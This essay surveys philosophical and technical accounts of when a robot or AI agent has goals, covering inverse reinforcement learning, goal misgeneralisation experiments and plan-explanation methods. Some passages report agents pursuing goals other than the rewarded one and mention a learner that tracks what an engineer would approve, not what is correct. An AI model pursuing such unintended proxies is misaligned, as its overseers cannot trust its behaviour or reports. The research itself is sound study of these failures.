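A mechanistic generalisation links one sensory kind of input to one motor kind of output, perhaps with a few adjustable settings. "A dark spot of a certain size" is a sensory kind, but "evidence that food is available" is not, because a smell, a rustle and a footprint can all be evidence of food without having anything else in common. Similarly, "extending the arm" is a motor kind, but "doing something likely to get food" is not.

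The vending machine fails the first requirement. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine with two states. In the first, it gives a Coke for a dime, and a nickel moves it to the second, where it gives a Coke for a nickel. Block called the second state a simple analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine in this state doesn't do what it "thinks" will bring it a nickel, since nothing it does is a means of getting one. The thermostat is a better candidate because its switch does bring about the supposed goal, but it fails the second requirement.

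The chameleon is a less clear case. When it flicks out its tongue and catches a fly, people can plausibly say that it wants the fly and thinks this is the way to get it. But suppose biologists find that one simple mechanism is responsible, with the fly's distance triggering the tongue and the fly's position setting the tongue's direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to react with "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he treats this as evidence for his condition. An animal that hunts rabbits by running, digging, leaping or keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells, does meet the condition. An observer can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow, and no single physical mechanism would group those behaviours together.

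Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition makes an intentional explanation spurious for any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that "only one way" is ambiguous. If the creature always makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he accepts that the explanation is spurious and denies that intuition strongly opposes this. If it makes one kind of movement in response to many kinds of clue, it does seem to be pursuing a goal, but it also satisfies the condition, because the variety of clues prevents a single mechanistic generalisation. Donald Davidson worried instead that a creature could lose its goals because scientists discovered its mechanism. Bennett answers that the condition concerns whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it.

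Bennett's reply to Peacocke rests partly on his intuition about the simple creature, and someone who does not share that intuition has little reason to be persuaded. The condition is better supported by what the intentional account adds. If "blue reading above the threshold, so fire" already covers every shot the laser robot makes, then "to destroy blue objects" adds only mistakes about holograms. But suppose a household robot gets the ball by reaching, by pushing a chair aside or by asking someone to open a door, and locates it from a camera image, a sound or a spoken report. Then "to get the ball" groups events that no simple rule about pixels and joints would group.

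Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree, with many cases where talk of goals is "permissible but not very good", and this suits robots. A robot controlled by one neural network may still meet the condition, since the network may link very different inputs to very different movements, and these links need not reduce to one generalisation with a few settings.

In Bennett's view, a goal explains a system's behaviour only if something also explains why the system has so many different mechanisms with the same result. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. They happen to be the only cities he knows with a certain system of local government. "Joe hates cities with that system" is true of all forty, but it explains none of his hatreds and gives no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. A bundle of mechanisms that all happened to help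 a robot get the ball would be a similar coincidence. Evolution can explain why a system's mechanisms share a result, and so can a designer who included them for the sake of the goal, or the system's own ability to learn what works.

### Purposes from design, training or selection

Other philosophers start with a system's history. On a widely held theory of biological function, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. This function sets a standard for the heart's activity, so a heart can malfunction. But the heart doesn't pursue goals, and in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks what kind of history produces a goal as well as a function.

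He compares two neural networks. AlexNet sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, it guesses the category of each image. An algorithm then compares the guess with the correct label and adjusts the network. AlexNet learns to label pandas "panda", but its guesses don't affect which image comes next. The other network, DQN, learns to play Atari video games. It receives the screen and the score, and its moves change what it sees next. Nobody tells it the correct move, and a move that earns nothing now may be necessary for a high score later.

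DQN learns the value of such moves by a method called Q-learning. Let Q(s, a) be its current estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After the action, it receives an immediate reward R and finds itself in a new situation s′, where the best available action is a′. It then adjusts the old estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose a robot has to open a gate, which earns nothing, before it can drive to a dock, which earns 10 and ends the run. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the error. On the first run, opening the gate produces an error of zero, but driving to the dock produces an error of 10, so the estimate for driving rises to 5. On the second run, the error for opening the gate is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate rises to 2.25.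 The robot has come to favour opening the gate because of what this makes possible.

Butlin uses this kind of sensitivity as the criterion for having goals. A system has goals if it has learned to select some of its outputs in response to its inputs, and if that learning depended on how its actions lead to later situations and rewards. DQN has goals by this criterion, but AlexNet does not. DQN would keep its goals if engineers stopped its training, because the earlier learning would still explain what it does.

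The account has more surprising consequences for other machines. A robot programmed to move efficiently through one particular maze doesn't have a goal in this sense, because it has learned nothing. Nor does a network trained to copy DQN's moves from labelled examples, even if it plays exactly as DQN does. A robot arm trained only by copying recorded human movements would presumably have no goal either. Bennett, by contrast, would allow people to explain a machine's behaviour by a goal G if a designer gave it its many mechanisms so that it would achieve G, even if the machine never learns.

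Butlin's exclusion of designed machines is hard to accept for a household robot with a planner. Programmers might give it the goal "toys in the basket" and a complete model of the room, and leave it to work out the steps. On his account the robot would have no goal, even though assuming that it aims to get the toys into the basket would let us correctly predict much of what it would do if the toys or the basket were elsewhere. Butlin does not claim to cover every use of "goal", and says that his account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

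A robot's history also seems to explain something other than what the owner wants to know. Suppose two robots run identical software this evening, but one acquired it by trial and error and the other received a copy. Both would respond in the same way tonight if the ball, the furniture or the instructions were different. Their histories explain why they have these dispositions. A past reward can explain why a robot turned left just now only if it left something in the robot that made it turn.

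### Goals stored in the robot

On the representational view, whether a robot has a purpose depends on what it represents. Castelfranchi's *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022) is about people, but its distinctions also apply to machines. It separates behaviour that merely has a function from two kinds of behaviour in which the agent represents a result in advance.

One kind depends on what he calls an anticipatory classifier, in which a condition triggers an action that comes with an expected result. For example, a driver brakes automatically and expects the car to slow down. If it does, the link between condition and action grows stronger. The expectation explains why the habit persists, but the condition, not the result, starts the process.

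With a true goal, the order is reversed. The agent compares a representation of the desired state with the world and, if they don't match, looks for an action to reduce the difference. In an example Castelfranchi takes from the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram, a person hammering a nail compares an image of the nail driven in with how the nail looks now. The goal doesn't have to be in words. He adds that behaviour can move between the two kinds. A learner decides to stop at a red light, an experienced driver stops without thinking, and the same driver has to decide again when an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on.

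Suppose engineers modify the laser robot so that when it fires at a blue reading, it expects the blue to disappear, and it becomes less likely to fire if the blue remains. In the room with the hologram, it would eventually stop firing. A robot that truly had the goal of having no blue in the room would respond to the mismatch by looking for another way to remove the blue. If it knew enough about projectors, it might switch off the one producing the hologram.

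In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai describes a third version. This robot models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting at a blue cell will change its colour, and assigns a negative value to blue cells. It behaves exactly like the original, but it represents an outcome with less blue and chooses shots because it predicts that they will bring that outcome about. The wasted shots at the hologram therefore do not by themselves show that a robot has no goal, since it may have a goal and a false model of the world. Dai adds that the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells, so it is unclear what this robot's goal amounts to outside its own model.

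An opponent can object that the representational view is too strict. Brozzo (2022), in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, notes that a mechanical arm's movements may be directed at picking up a teacup without any mental state that represents this outcome. Dennett argues that a well-designed system can follow a sensible rule without storing it, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. These points show that "directed at" has a weaker sense that requires no stored goal. The view can also be too permissive. If a programmer writes "goal = help the user" in a file that no other part of the software reads, the robot stores a description of a goal, but the description has no effect on what it does.

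In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) suggests that the historical and representational views need not compete, because he argues that they describe different kinds of purposive action. In his example, Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. Some philosophers say that whether he bought them because she likes lilies, rather than because she appreciates flowers of any kind, depends on what he believes. Others say it depends on the conditions under which his action normally succeeds. If a robot goes to the kitchen "because there are crumbs there", the representational view would require an entry for crumbs in the map it uses to choose a room. The historical view would require only that a history of finding crumbs there shaped its habit of going. An explanation that doesn't specify which kind of purpose is meant could suggest that the robot has a map of the crumbs when it has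 only the habit.

### The maker's purpose and the robot's

A statement about purpose can also be true of the people who built a robot but false of the robot itself. In a summary of their article, Arnold and colleagues ask what purposes a robot's "design had those actions pursue". A correct answer to that question can still fail their requirement that an explanation match how the robot works internally.

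Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot that its manufacturer describes as helping the nurses. The robot stores a destination, a map, and a record of whether its drawer is open, but it has no representation of nurses' needs or of what would count as help. It may be true that the robot was built to help the nurses, but saying that it is going to the fourth floor to help them is misleading if this means that the prospect of helping guides it. Suppose the nurses there are moving a patient through a narrow corridor, and a delivery would get in their way. A robot whose own goal was to help, and which could recognise the problem, would have a reason to wait. This robot continues to its destination because nothing in its software relates the delivery to whether anyone benefits.

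Adding the word "help" to the robot's explanations would not change this. Engineers would have to give it a way to tell when a delivery helps and when it hinders, and connect that to how it chooses its actions. Until then, it could truthfully tell the nurses that its makers built it to assist the staff and, separately, that it is taking this box to the fourth floor.

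## Can watching a robot at one task reveal its purpose?

Suppose the ball has been in the north-east corner of the living room every evening, and the robot has gone there each time. Its goal may be to reach the ball, or it may be to reach that corner, perhaps because the ball was always there during its training. Both accounts predict every trip the owner has seen, so more evenings of the same kind won't help her choose between them. Moving the ball can help, but some competing accounts of a robot's purpose predict the same behaviour however she rearranges the room.

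### Moving the ball

Bayes' rule gives the value of each observation. Suppose the owner considers only two accounts, "go to the ball" and "go to the north-east corner", and thinks them equally likely. The robot chooses between the north-east and south-west corners, and follows its goal 90 per cent of the time. While the ball is in the north-east corner, both accounts give a trip there a probability of 0.9. After one such trip, the probability of the ball account is

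(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5,

and it is still 0.5 after a hundred.

One evening she puts the ball in the south-west corner, and the robot goes there. This had a probability of 0.9 under the ball account and 0.1 under the corner account, so the ball account now has a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. If the same thing happens again, that probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. If the robot had gone to the north-east corner both times, the corner account would have reached 0.988 instead.

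The calculation treats the two trips as independent. If glare from a window hides the ball whenever it is in the south-west corner, the robot will make the same mistake every time, and a second trip adds little evidence. The calculation also assumes that the robot knows where the ball is. A robot that wants the ball but has not noticed that it was moved will go to the old corner. The owner should therefore check that the robot can detect the ball in its new place before concluding that the robot doesn't want it.

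She may also have left out an account. If the ball is red, "go to anything red" predicts the same trips as "go to the ball". If all three accounts start out equally likely, then after two successful trials the ball and red accounts each have a probability of about 0.497, and the corner account has a probability close to zero. To tell the ball and red accounts apart, she needs to test the robot with a blue ball and a red cushion.

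### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system is given a reward and learns behaviour that earns it, as DQN did with Atari scores. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to work backwards from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The reward represents the robot's purpose, for example 10 for reaching the ball and 0 for everything else.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given policy. They assume that the observer knows what each action leads to and that the policy, π, is optimal, meaning that it earns as much discounted reward as possible. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A reward fits if, for every state and every action,

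Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a).

In other words, no other action would ever have been better than the one the robot took. Many rewards meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere. With that reward both sides are always 0, so every policy is optimal, including the one that goes to the ball each evening. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, describes such rewards as "just silly", but the behaviour does not rule them out.

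Five trips in a row to the same corner are good evidence that the robot isn't picking between the two corners at random. They would be about 19 times as probable for a robot that follows a goal 90 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ against 0.5⁵). But a robot with no preferences wouldn't have to wander. It could always go to the same corner out of habit, and that would be optimal for it too.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Engineers can use that reward to imitate the behaviour, but it doesn't establish the robot's purpose. When the ball is in the north-east corner, a reward for reaching the ball and a reward for reaching the corner give the same margin.

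*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterised which rewards are consistent with an optimal policy in a single environment. It follows that, for any long-run values assigned to the states, there are rewards that give the states those values and make the observed actions the best ones.

### Choosing the environments

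In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh asked what an observer could learn if she chose the environments herself. In their setting, the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, so it is a list with one number for each state. The agent acts optimally, and the observer sees what it would do in every state.

Amin and Singh first set aside differences between rewards that can never affect behaviour. For example, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to every state's reward leaves behaviour unchanged. They call this representational unidentifiability, and they include in it the fact that a constant reward is always consistent with the observed behaviour. Experimental unidentifiability remains when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the observer has tried.

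An observer with complete control over where each action leads can provably reduce the experimental kind of ambiguity about a robot's reward to any desired precision, as long as the true reward is not constant. The number of environments she needs grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error she will accept.

In a house with eight places, the experimenter pairs them so that, in each place, one action keeps the robot there and another sends it to the other place in the pair. The robot's choices show which of the two it prefers. Each experiment halves the number of candidates, so three experiments find its favourite place and three more find its least favourite. In each of the other places, she then offers the robot a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the favourite or the least favourite. She adjusts the odds after each choice, halving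 the range of possible values. After seven of these experiments, she knows the value of every place to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 for the least favourite to 1 for the favourite.

No owner can arrange for a robot that steps towards the sofa to end up in the kitchen a third of the time, and Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic. They therefore also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a grid. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. The experimenter can find out by building a maze in which x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent goes to y, then y has some value to it, and the distances indicate how much. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10, even the best method that used a single maze was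 off by more than 5 on average for the square whose reward it estimated least accurately.

A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), points out that most earlier work used a fixed environment and aimed to reproduce the behaviour seen there. A method can achieve that aim and still be wrong about the goal.

### Rewards that no rearrangement can separate

Amin and Singh's proof depends on the form of their reward. If the reward for a step can depend on both the state the robot leaves, s, and the state it reaches, s′, one ambiguity survives every change to the environment. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, with 0 for states that end the task. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward R with

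R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding these terms to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The robot gains γΦ(s′) when it arrives in a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for γ times as much, and the two cancel. Only −Φ for the robot's starting state remains, and this is the same for every path from there. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive scaling may alter the optimal policy.

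For example, two imaginary robots start in the hall with γ = 0.9, and each can reach the ball in two steps through the kitchen. The ball robot's only reward is 10 for reaching the ball, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The doorway robot gets the same 10, plus a shaping term with Φ = 8 at a side doorway and Φ = 0 everywhere else. It gains 7.2 on entering the doorway, loses 0.8 for each further step it stays there, and loses 8 on leaving.

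The doorway robot gains nothing overall from visiting the doorway, though an engineer who read this list of rewards might conclude that it likes doorways. If it steps in and out again, the loss of 8 comes a step later and counts for 7.2, which cancels the gain. If it enters and stays for ever, the rewards also add up to zero. The doorway robot therefore fetches the ball by the same route as the ball robot, and would still do so wherever anyone put the ball, the walls or the furniture.

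This is consistent with Amin and Singh's result because the shaping term depends on the states at both the start and end of a step. It can't be part of a reward function that has one number per state unless Φ is the same everywhere, in which case it only adds a constant.

Engineers could tell the two robots apart by changing γ. Suppose they lower it to 0.5 and keep the reward for each step the same. The trip to the ball is now worth 5 to both robots. But standing in the doorway for ever is worth 7.2 − 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 6.4 to the doorway robot, so it stays there and never fetches the ball. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that if an agent's choices keep some randomness, an observer can recover its reward, up to a constant, by watching it pursue that reward under two different discount factors. Watching the agent in sufficiently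 different environments also works in their setting, because the reward depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads.

Amin and Singh regard representational ambiguity as superficial, which is hard to dispute for scaling and added constants. It is less clearly superficial for the doorway robot. An owner who only wants to know what the robot would do in other rooms can ignore the shaping term, but an engineer who plans to change γ needs to know about it.

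When rewards depend on where an action leads, a robot's behaviour in one environment can also be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. For example, if a door sticks half the time, pushing it has an expected reward of 5 both for a robot that gets 10 when it opens and 0 when it sticks, and for a robot with those rewards reversed. If the robots are otherwise the same, they behave identically until someone oils the hinge and the door sticks less often. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can arise for every action whose consequences differ between the two environments. Unlike the ambiguity from the shaping term, it shrinks when the observer watches the robot in both.

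### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The training levels varied in other ways, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent seeking the coin and one seeking the end of the level would have behaved alike. When the coin was placed at random in the test levels, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

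The agent's behaviour fits "move right", but it might instead have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which favours "move right". Yet the network's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, so the agent's movements and its reward estimates suggested different goals.

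When 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But the amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

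In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and watching it find yellow lines could not have revealed which one it would follow.

The training reward in these experiments was correct, so correct feedback is not enough to determine which goal an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say about it. The two goals lead to different judgements only on code that deceives the engineer.

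Behaviour in a new setting can at least help distinguish a wrong goal from a breakdown. Langosco and colleagues compared how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a policy that had not been optimised for anything. In a small grid world, an agent that travelled to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of 0.07.

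### Later tests on agents and robots

Work since 2025 has studied how to prevent and predict goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training to maximise average reward with training to minimise maximum regret. If the ball is in the corner in 999 rooms out of 1,000, an agent that always goes to the corner loses almost nothing on average, so training that approximately maximises average reward may leave that goal in place. Minimax regret training instead minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible result in any room, and this agent's shortfall is large in the room where the ball is elsewhere. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible with the average-reward objective but not with minimax regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust, though they did not always find the minimax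 regret policy.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one goal and then another. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs. Although training had never required the agents to choose, a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so a test on one agent is a poor guide to another. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Two agents may therefore be equally good at their current task but pursue different goals elsewhere because they learned different tasks before it.

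Vision-language-action models often fail a version of the moved-ball test. The benchmark *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes familiar simulated tasks, for example by swapping the requested object with another one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to test six of these models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeds at 96.8 per cent of the original tasks, but on the set of tasks that vary the object, it succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time once the requested object had moved. In a closer study of five tasks, five of the six models almost always closed the gripper where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

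This result suggests that the robots go to a familiar place, but it doesn't show how they select it. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three of the models went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, went to the place where the requested object had been in training. If an owner asked for the cup instead of the ball, a household robot of the first kind would still go to the ball's usual corner, while one of the second kind would go to the cup's usual shelf, even with the cup in plain view on the table. Moving the ball and asking for it would not reveal this difference, because both robots would go to the ball's usual corner.

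The results for π0.5 also show a weakness in the Bayesian calculation, which compares only the accounts it is given. If those were just "ball" and "corner", 42 trips to the object and 158 elsewhere would make the corner account almost certain. But the moved object did influence where π0.5 reached, so the right account may be that the object and the familiar place both affect its choice, with the familiar place usually having the stronger effect. Varying the task can rule out any account that predicts the wrong result and show which features of a situation affect the robot's choice, but it can't guarantee that the observer has considered the true account.

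Watching a robot at one task also can't always show why it fails. A model may return to the object's old place because it can't locate the object, or because it locates the object and something else overrides this. Zhang and colleagues write that "The behavior alone does not tell us which." To find out, they blocked connections inside π0.5. By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. This fell to 0 when they stopped the instruction from affecting how the network processed the camera images, and rose to 64 when they stopped it from affecting the movements directly. So π0.5 was using the camera images, and the direct influence of the instruction was pulling the arm back to the old place. With that direct connection blocked, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts in the original scenes, so someone who watched it only at the familiar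 tasks would have seen almost no sign that the connection mattered.

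## What does explaining a plan add to announcing the next steps?

Suppose an owner asks her household robot for a cold coke, and the robot announces its next five actions. It will take the only can from the fridge, carry it to the living room, hand it to her, fetch another can from the pantry and put that can in the fridge. The robot then does exactly that. The owner could predict every step, but she can't learn from the list why the robot goes to the pantry, whether it could skip that trip, or whether she will still get her drink if the pantry is empty.

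Someone who could only watch the robot would have to vary the situation to find out. But if a planner worked out the five steps, it used facts about what each step requires and changes. The robot can use the same facts to explain the plan.

### Causal links between steps

In the simplest kind of planning, a state is a set of facts about the world. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. A causal link (A, e, B) connects two actions in a plan. Action A makes the fact e true, B has e as a precondition, and no action between them makes e false. For example, fetching the second can leaves the robot holding a can, which is a precondition for putting it in the fridge. A link can also end at the goal. To find the links, a program takes each precondition and searches backwards through the plan for the nearest action that produced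 it.

The links show the owner that her drink doesn't depend on the pantry, because no link runs from the fourth or fifth step to handing her the coke. They can also reveal useless steps. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a step contributes no causal link, the plan can't be optimal, since the robot could leave that step out.

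Several systems turn each causal link into a sentence of the form "the robot does A in order to achieve e, which enables B". Lindner and Olz (2022) show in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* that such sentences can misstate the robot's purpose. In their example, a robot has to serve a coke and make sure that there is always coke in the fridge, which has room for only one can. Serving the coke empties the fridge, and the robot can refill the fridge only when it is empty, so there is a causal link from serving to refilling. The resulting explanation is that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge later, which gets the purpose backwards even though the link is correct.

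An effect can make a later action possible, necessary or both, and a causal link doesn't distinguish these cases. Lindner and Olz therefore add a counterfactual test. They suppose that a fact e, which holds just before an action, had been false at that moment. If the robot could then have reached the goal using only some of the steps that come after the action, in the same order, e made the action necessary, and they call it a demander of the action. A precondition that isn't a demander is a proper enabler.

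In the owner's case, the fridge is empty just before the robot goes to the pantry. If the fridge had held a can, the robot could have stopped at that point, so the empty fridge is a demander of the trip. Holding the second can is only an enabler of the last step, because the fridge would still need filling if the robot had no can. The robot can say that taking the first can left the fridge empty, so it has to fetch another. The owner then learns that she can save it the trip by putting a can in the fridge herself.

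The test also finds connections that causal links miss. Suppose a robot passes too close to someone and then apologises. A robot can apologise when it has done nothing wrong, so the offence isn't a precondition of the apology, and no causal link connects them. But without the offence the apology would have been unnecessary, so the offence is the apology's demander.

The same action can also need a different explanation when the goal is different. In another of Lindner and Olz's examples, a robot carries a chair from the office to the hallway. If the goal is to have the chair in the hallway, the fact that it is in the office merely enables the move, whereas if the goal is to get it out of the office, that fact requires the move. The robot's announcement and behaviour would be the same in both cases.

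Lindner and Olz tried the method on a robot that asks someone to open a laboratory door, drives through, and asks for the door to be shut again so that noise doesn't reach the office. Computing the links and sentences for this three-step plan took 120 milliseconds. But Lindner and Olz also prove that deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every long plan. With 30 steps remaining, a program that tried every selection of them would have over a billion to check.

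They also leave one problem about purpose unsolved. If someone orders coffee with a glass of water, serving either one achieves the goal of serving a drink. The plan doesn't show which was meant as the drink and which as an accompaniment.

### Goal-plan trees and rejected options

Links between steps show what each step does in the robot's plan, but not why the robot chose that plan over another. To explain that choice, the robot needs some record of its options. Robots with a belief-desire-intention design have one because they use their beliefs to choose among prewritten plans, as the rover in the radioactive waste store does.

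*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents the options as a goal-plan tree, with actions at the tips and goals above them. Some goals require the agent to complete everything directly below them, while others require it to choose one option. An option can have a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it.

In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get decent free coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is there, or buy good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes the coffee. Someone then asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

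The explanation program starts at that action and works up through the tree, collecting three kinds of factor:

- Desires are the goals above the action. The program leaves out goals that merely offer a choice, since "I wanted coffee" is less informative than "I wanted kitchen coffee".
- Beliefs include the conditions that made the action possible. They cover the preconditions of the action and of the actions before it, except those that the agent itself brought about along the way, and the conditions on the chosen options. They also include the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
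- Valuings are preferences. If another option was available and the agent did not take it, the program infers that the agent valued the chosen option more.

For the question about the card, this produces six factors:

| Factor | Kind | Source in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | The goal above getting a staff card |
| It had its own card | Belief | The condition for using its own card |
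| A staff card was available | Belief | The condition for kitchen coffee |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | The failed condition for office coffee |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | The other available way to get a card |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | The other available way to get coffee |

If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two factors remain: the agent had its own card, and it preferred using that one. The desire for kitchen coffee can't explain the choice, because either card would serve that goal. The program drops any goal that lies above both the action and the foil, along with its conditions, and keeps only the lowest point that the two share, where the agent chose between them.

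The foil determines how much shorter the answer becomes. For "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the same rules return all six factors, because the two courses of action separate at the top of the tree. These factors include Ann's absence, which has no bearing on the shop. On average, though, contrastive answers are much shorter than full ones. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, Winikoff found that once full explanations had more than about ten factors, the contrastive ones stayed at roughly the same median length however long the full ones became. People who read the contrastive answers also reported more trust in the system than those who read the full ones.

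A valuing gives the agent's preference but not the reason for it. For example, "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" leaves out that the kitchen coffee was free. If programmers add the good and bad effects of each option to the tree, the answer can include them.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) applies a similar method to an action that looks like a mistake. An owner asks a robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer to the table with the cups, but it goes to the dishwasher first. To explain this, a program gathers the conditions attached to the larger tasks that include the current one, then searches the remaining steps in order for the first that changes one of them. It finds that the dishwasher door is closed and that the robot is about to open it.

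Wang and colleagues asked 33 people to rate different explanations of such surprises from 1 to 5, using written scenarios. Explanations that named only the action averaged 1.53, and those that named only the high-level goal averaged 1.59. Explanations that included the relevant circumstances averaged 4.38. The owner in this scenario already knows the goal, because she set it, but she doesn't know how the odd first step is connected to it.

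### Correcting the listener's model

Whether a step looks odd depends on what the listener believes about the task. Wang and colleagues list which actions the listener expects to follow which, and the robot explains any action she wouldn't expect after the previous one. Chakraborti and colleagues instead represent her whole understanding of the task. They argue that a plan puzzles people when a different plan is better according to their own understanding. The robot should then correct that understanding, a process they call model reconciliation.

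Let Mᴿ be the robot's model of the task and Mᴴ the human's. Each contains the initial facts, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of every action. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails in that model, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest in its own model:

C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ).

An explanation is a set of corrections that turns Mᴴ into a new model, M′, and every correction must agree with the robot's model. The explanation is complete if

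C(π*, M′) = C*(M′).

After a complete explanation, the listener can no longer think of a better plan than the robot's. The minimally complete explanation achieves this with the fewest corrections.

The trip to the pantry is easy to explain. The owner thinks the goal is to bring her a cold coke, which takes three steps. If all steps count equally, the robot's five-step plan is two steps too long in her model. The smallest explanation is a single correction about the robot's purpose, which is also to have a coke in the fridge at the end. If the pantry cans are warm, the robot can't serve her one of those instead, so no shorter plan achieves both parts of the goal.

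The correction may also concern how the robot works. Chakraborti and colleagues use Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To take a block to another place, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about these requirements expects the same steps without the tuck. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

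This explanation can stop working if the person learns more. Suppose she later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. She will then think that Fetch has left out a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, that no further true correction can undermine. The smallest one for Fetch has two parts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it.

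This stricter explanation still leaves a natural question open: "Why did you tuck your arm instead of just crouching?" The person knows that Fetch can also lower its torso by crouching, and she hasn't learned that it must tuck its arm. If crouching and tucking are equally good in her model, the robot's plan satisfies the formal condition, because she can't find a better one. But she still can't see why the robot rejected the plan that uses crouching.

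In tests on standard planning problems, minimal explanations were sometimes much shorter than a full list of differences. When the two models differed in ten ways, one to three corrections were enough. But finding them could be slow. For one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

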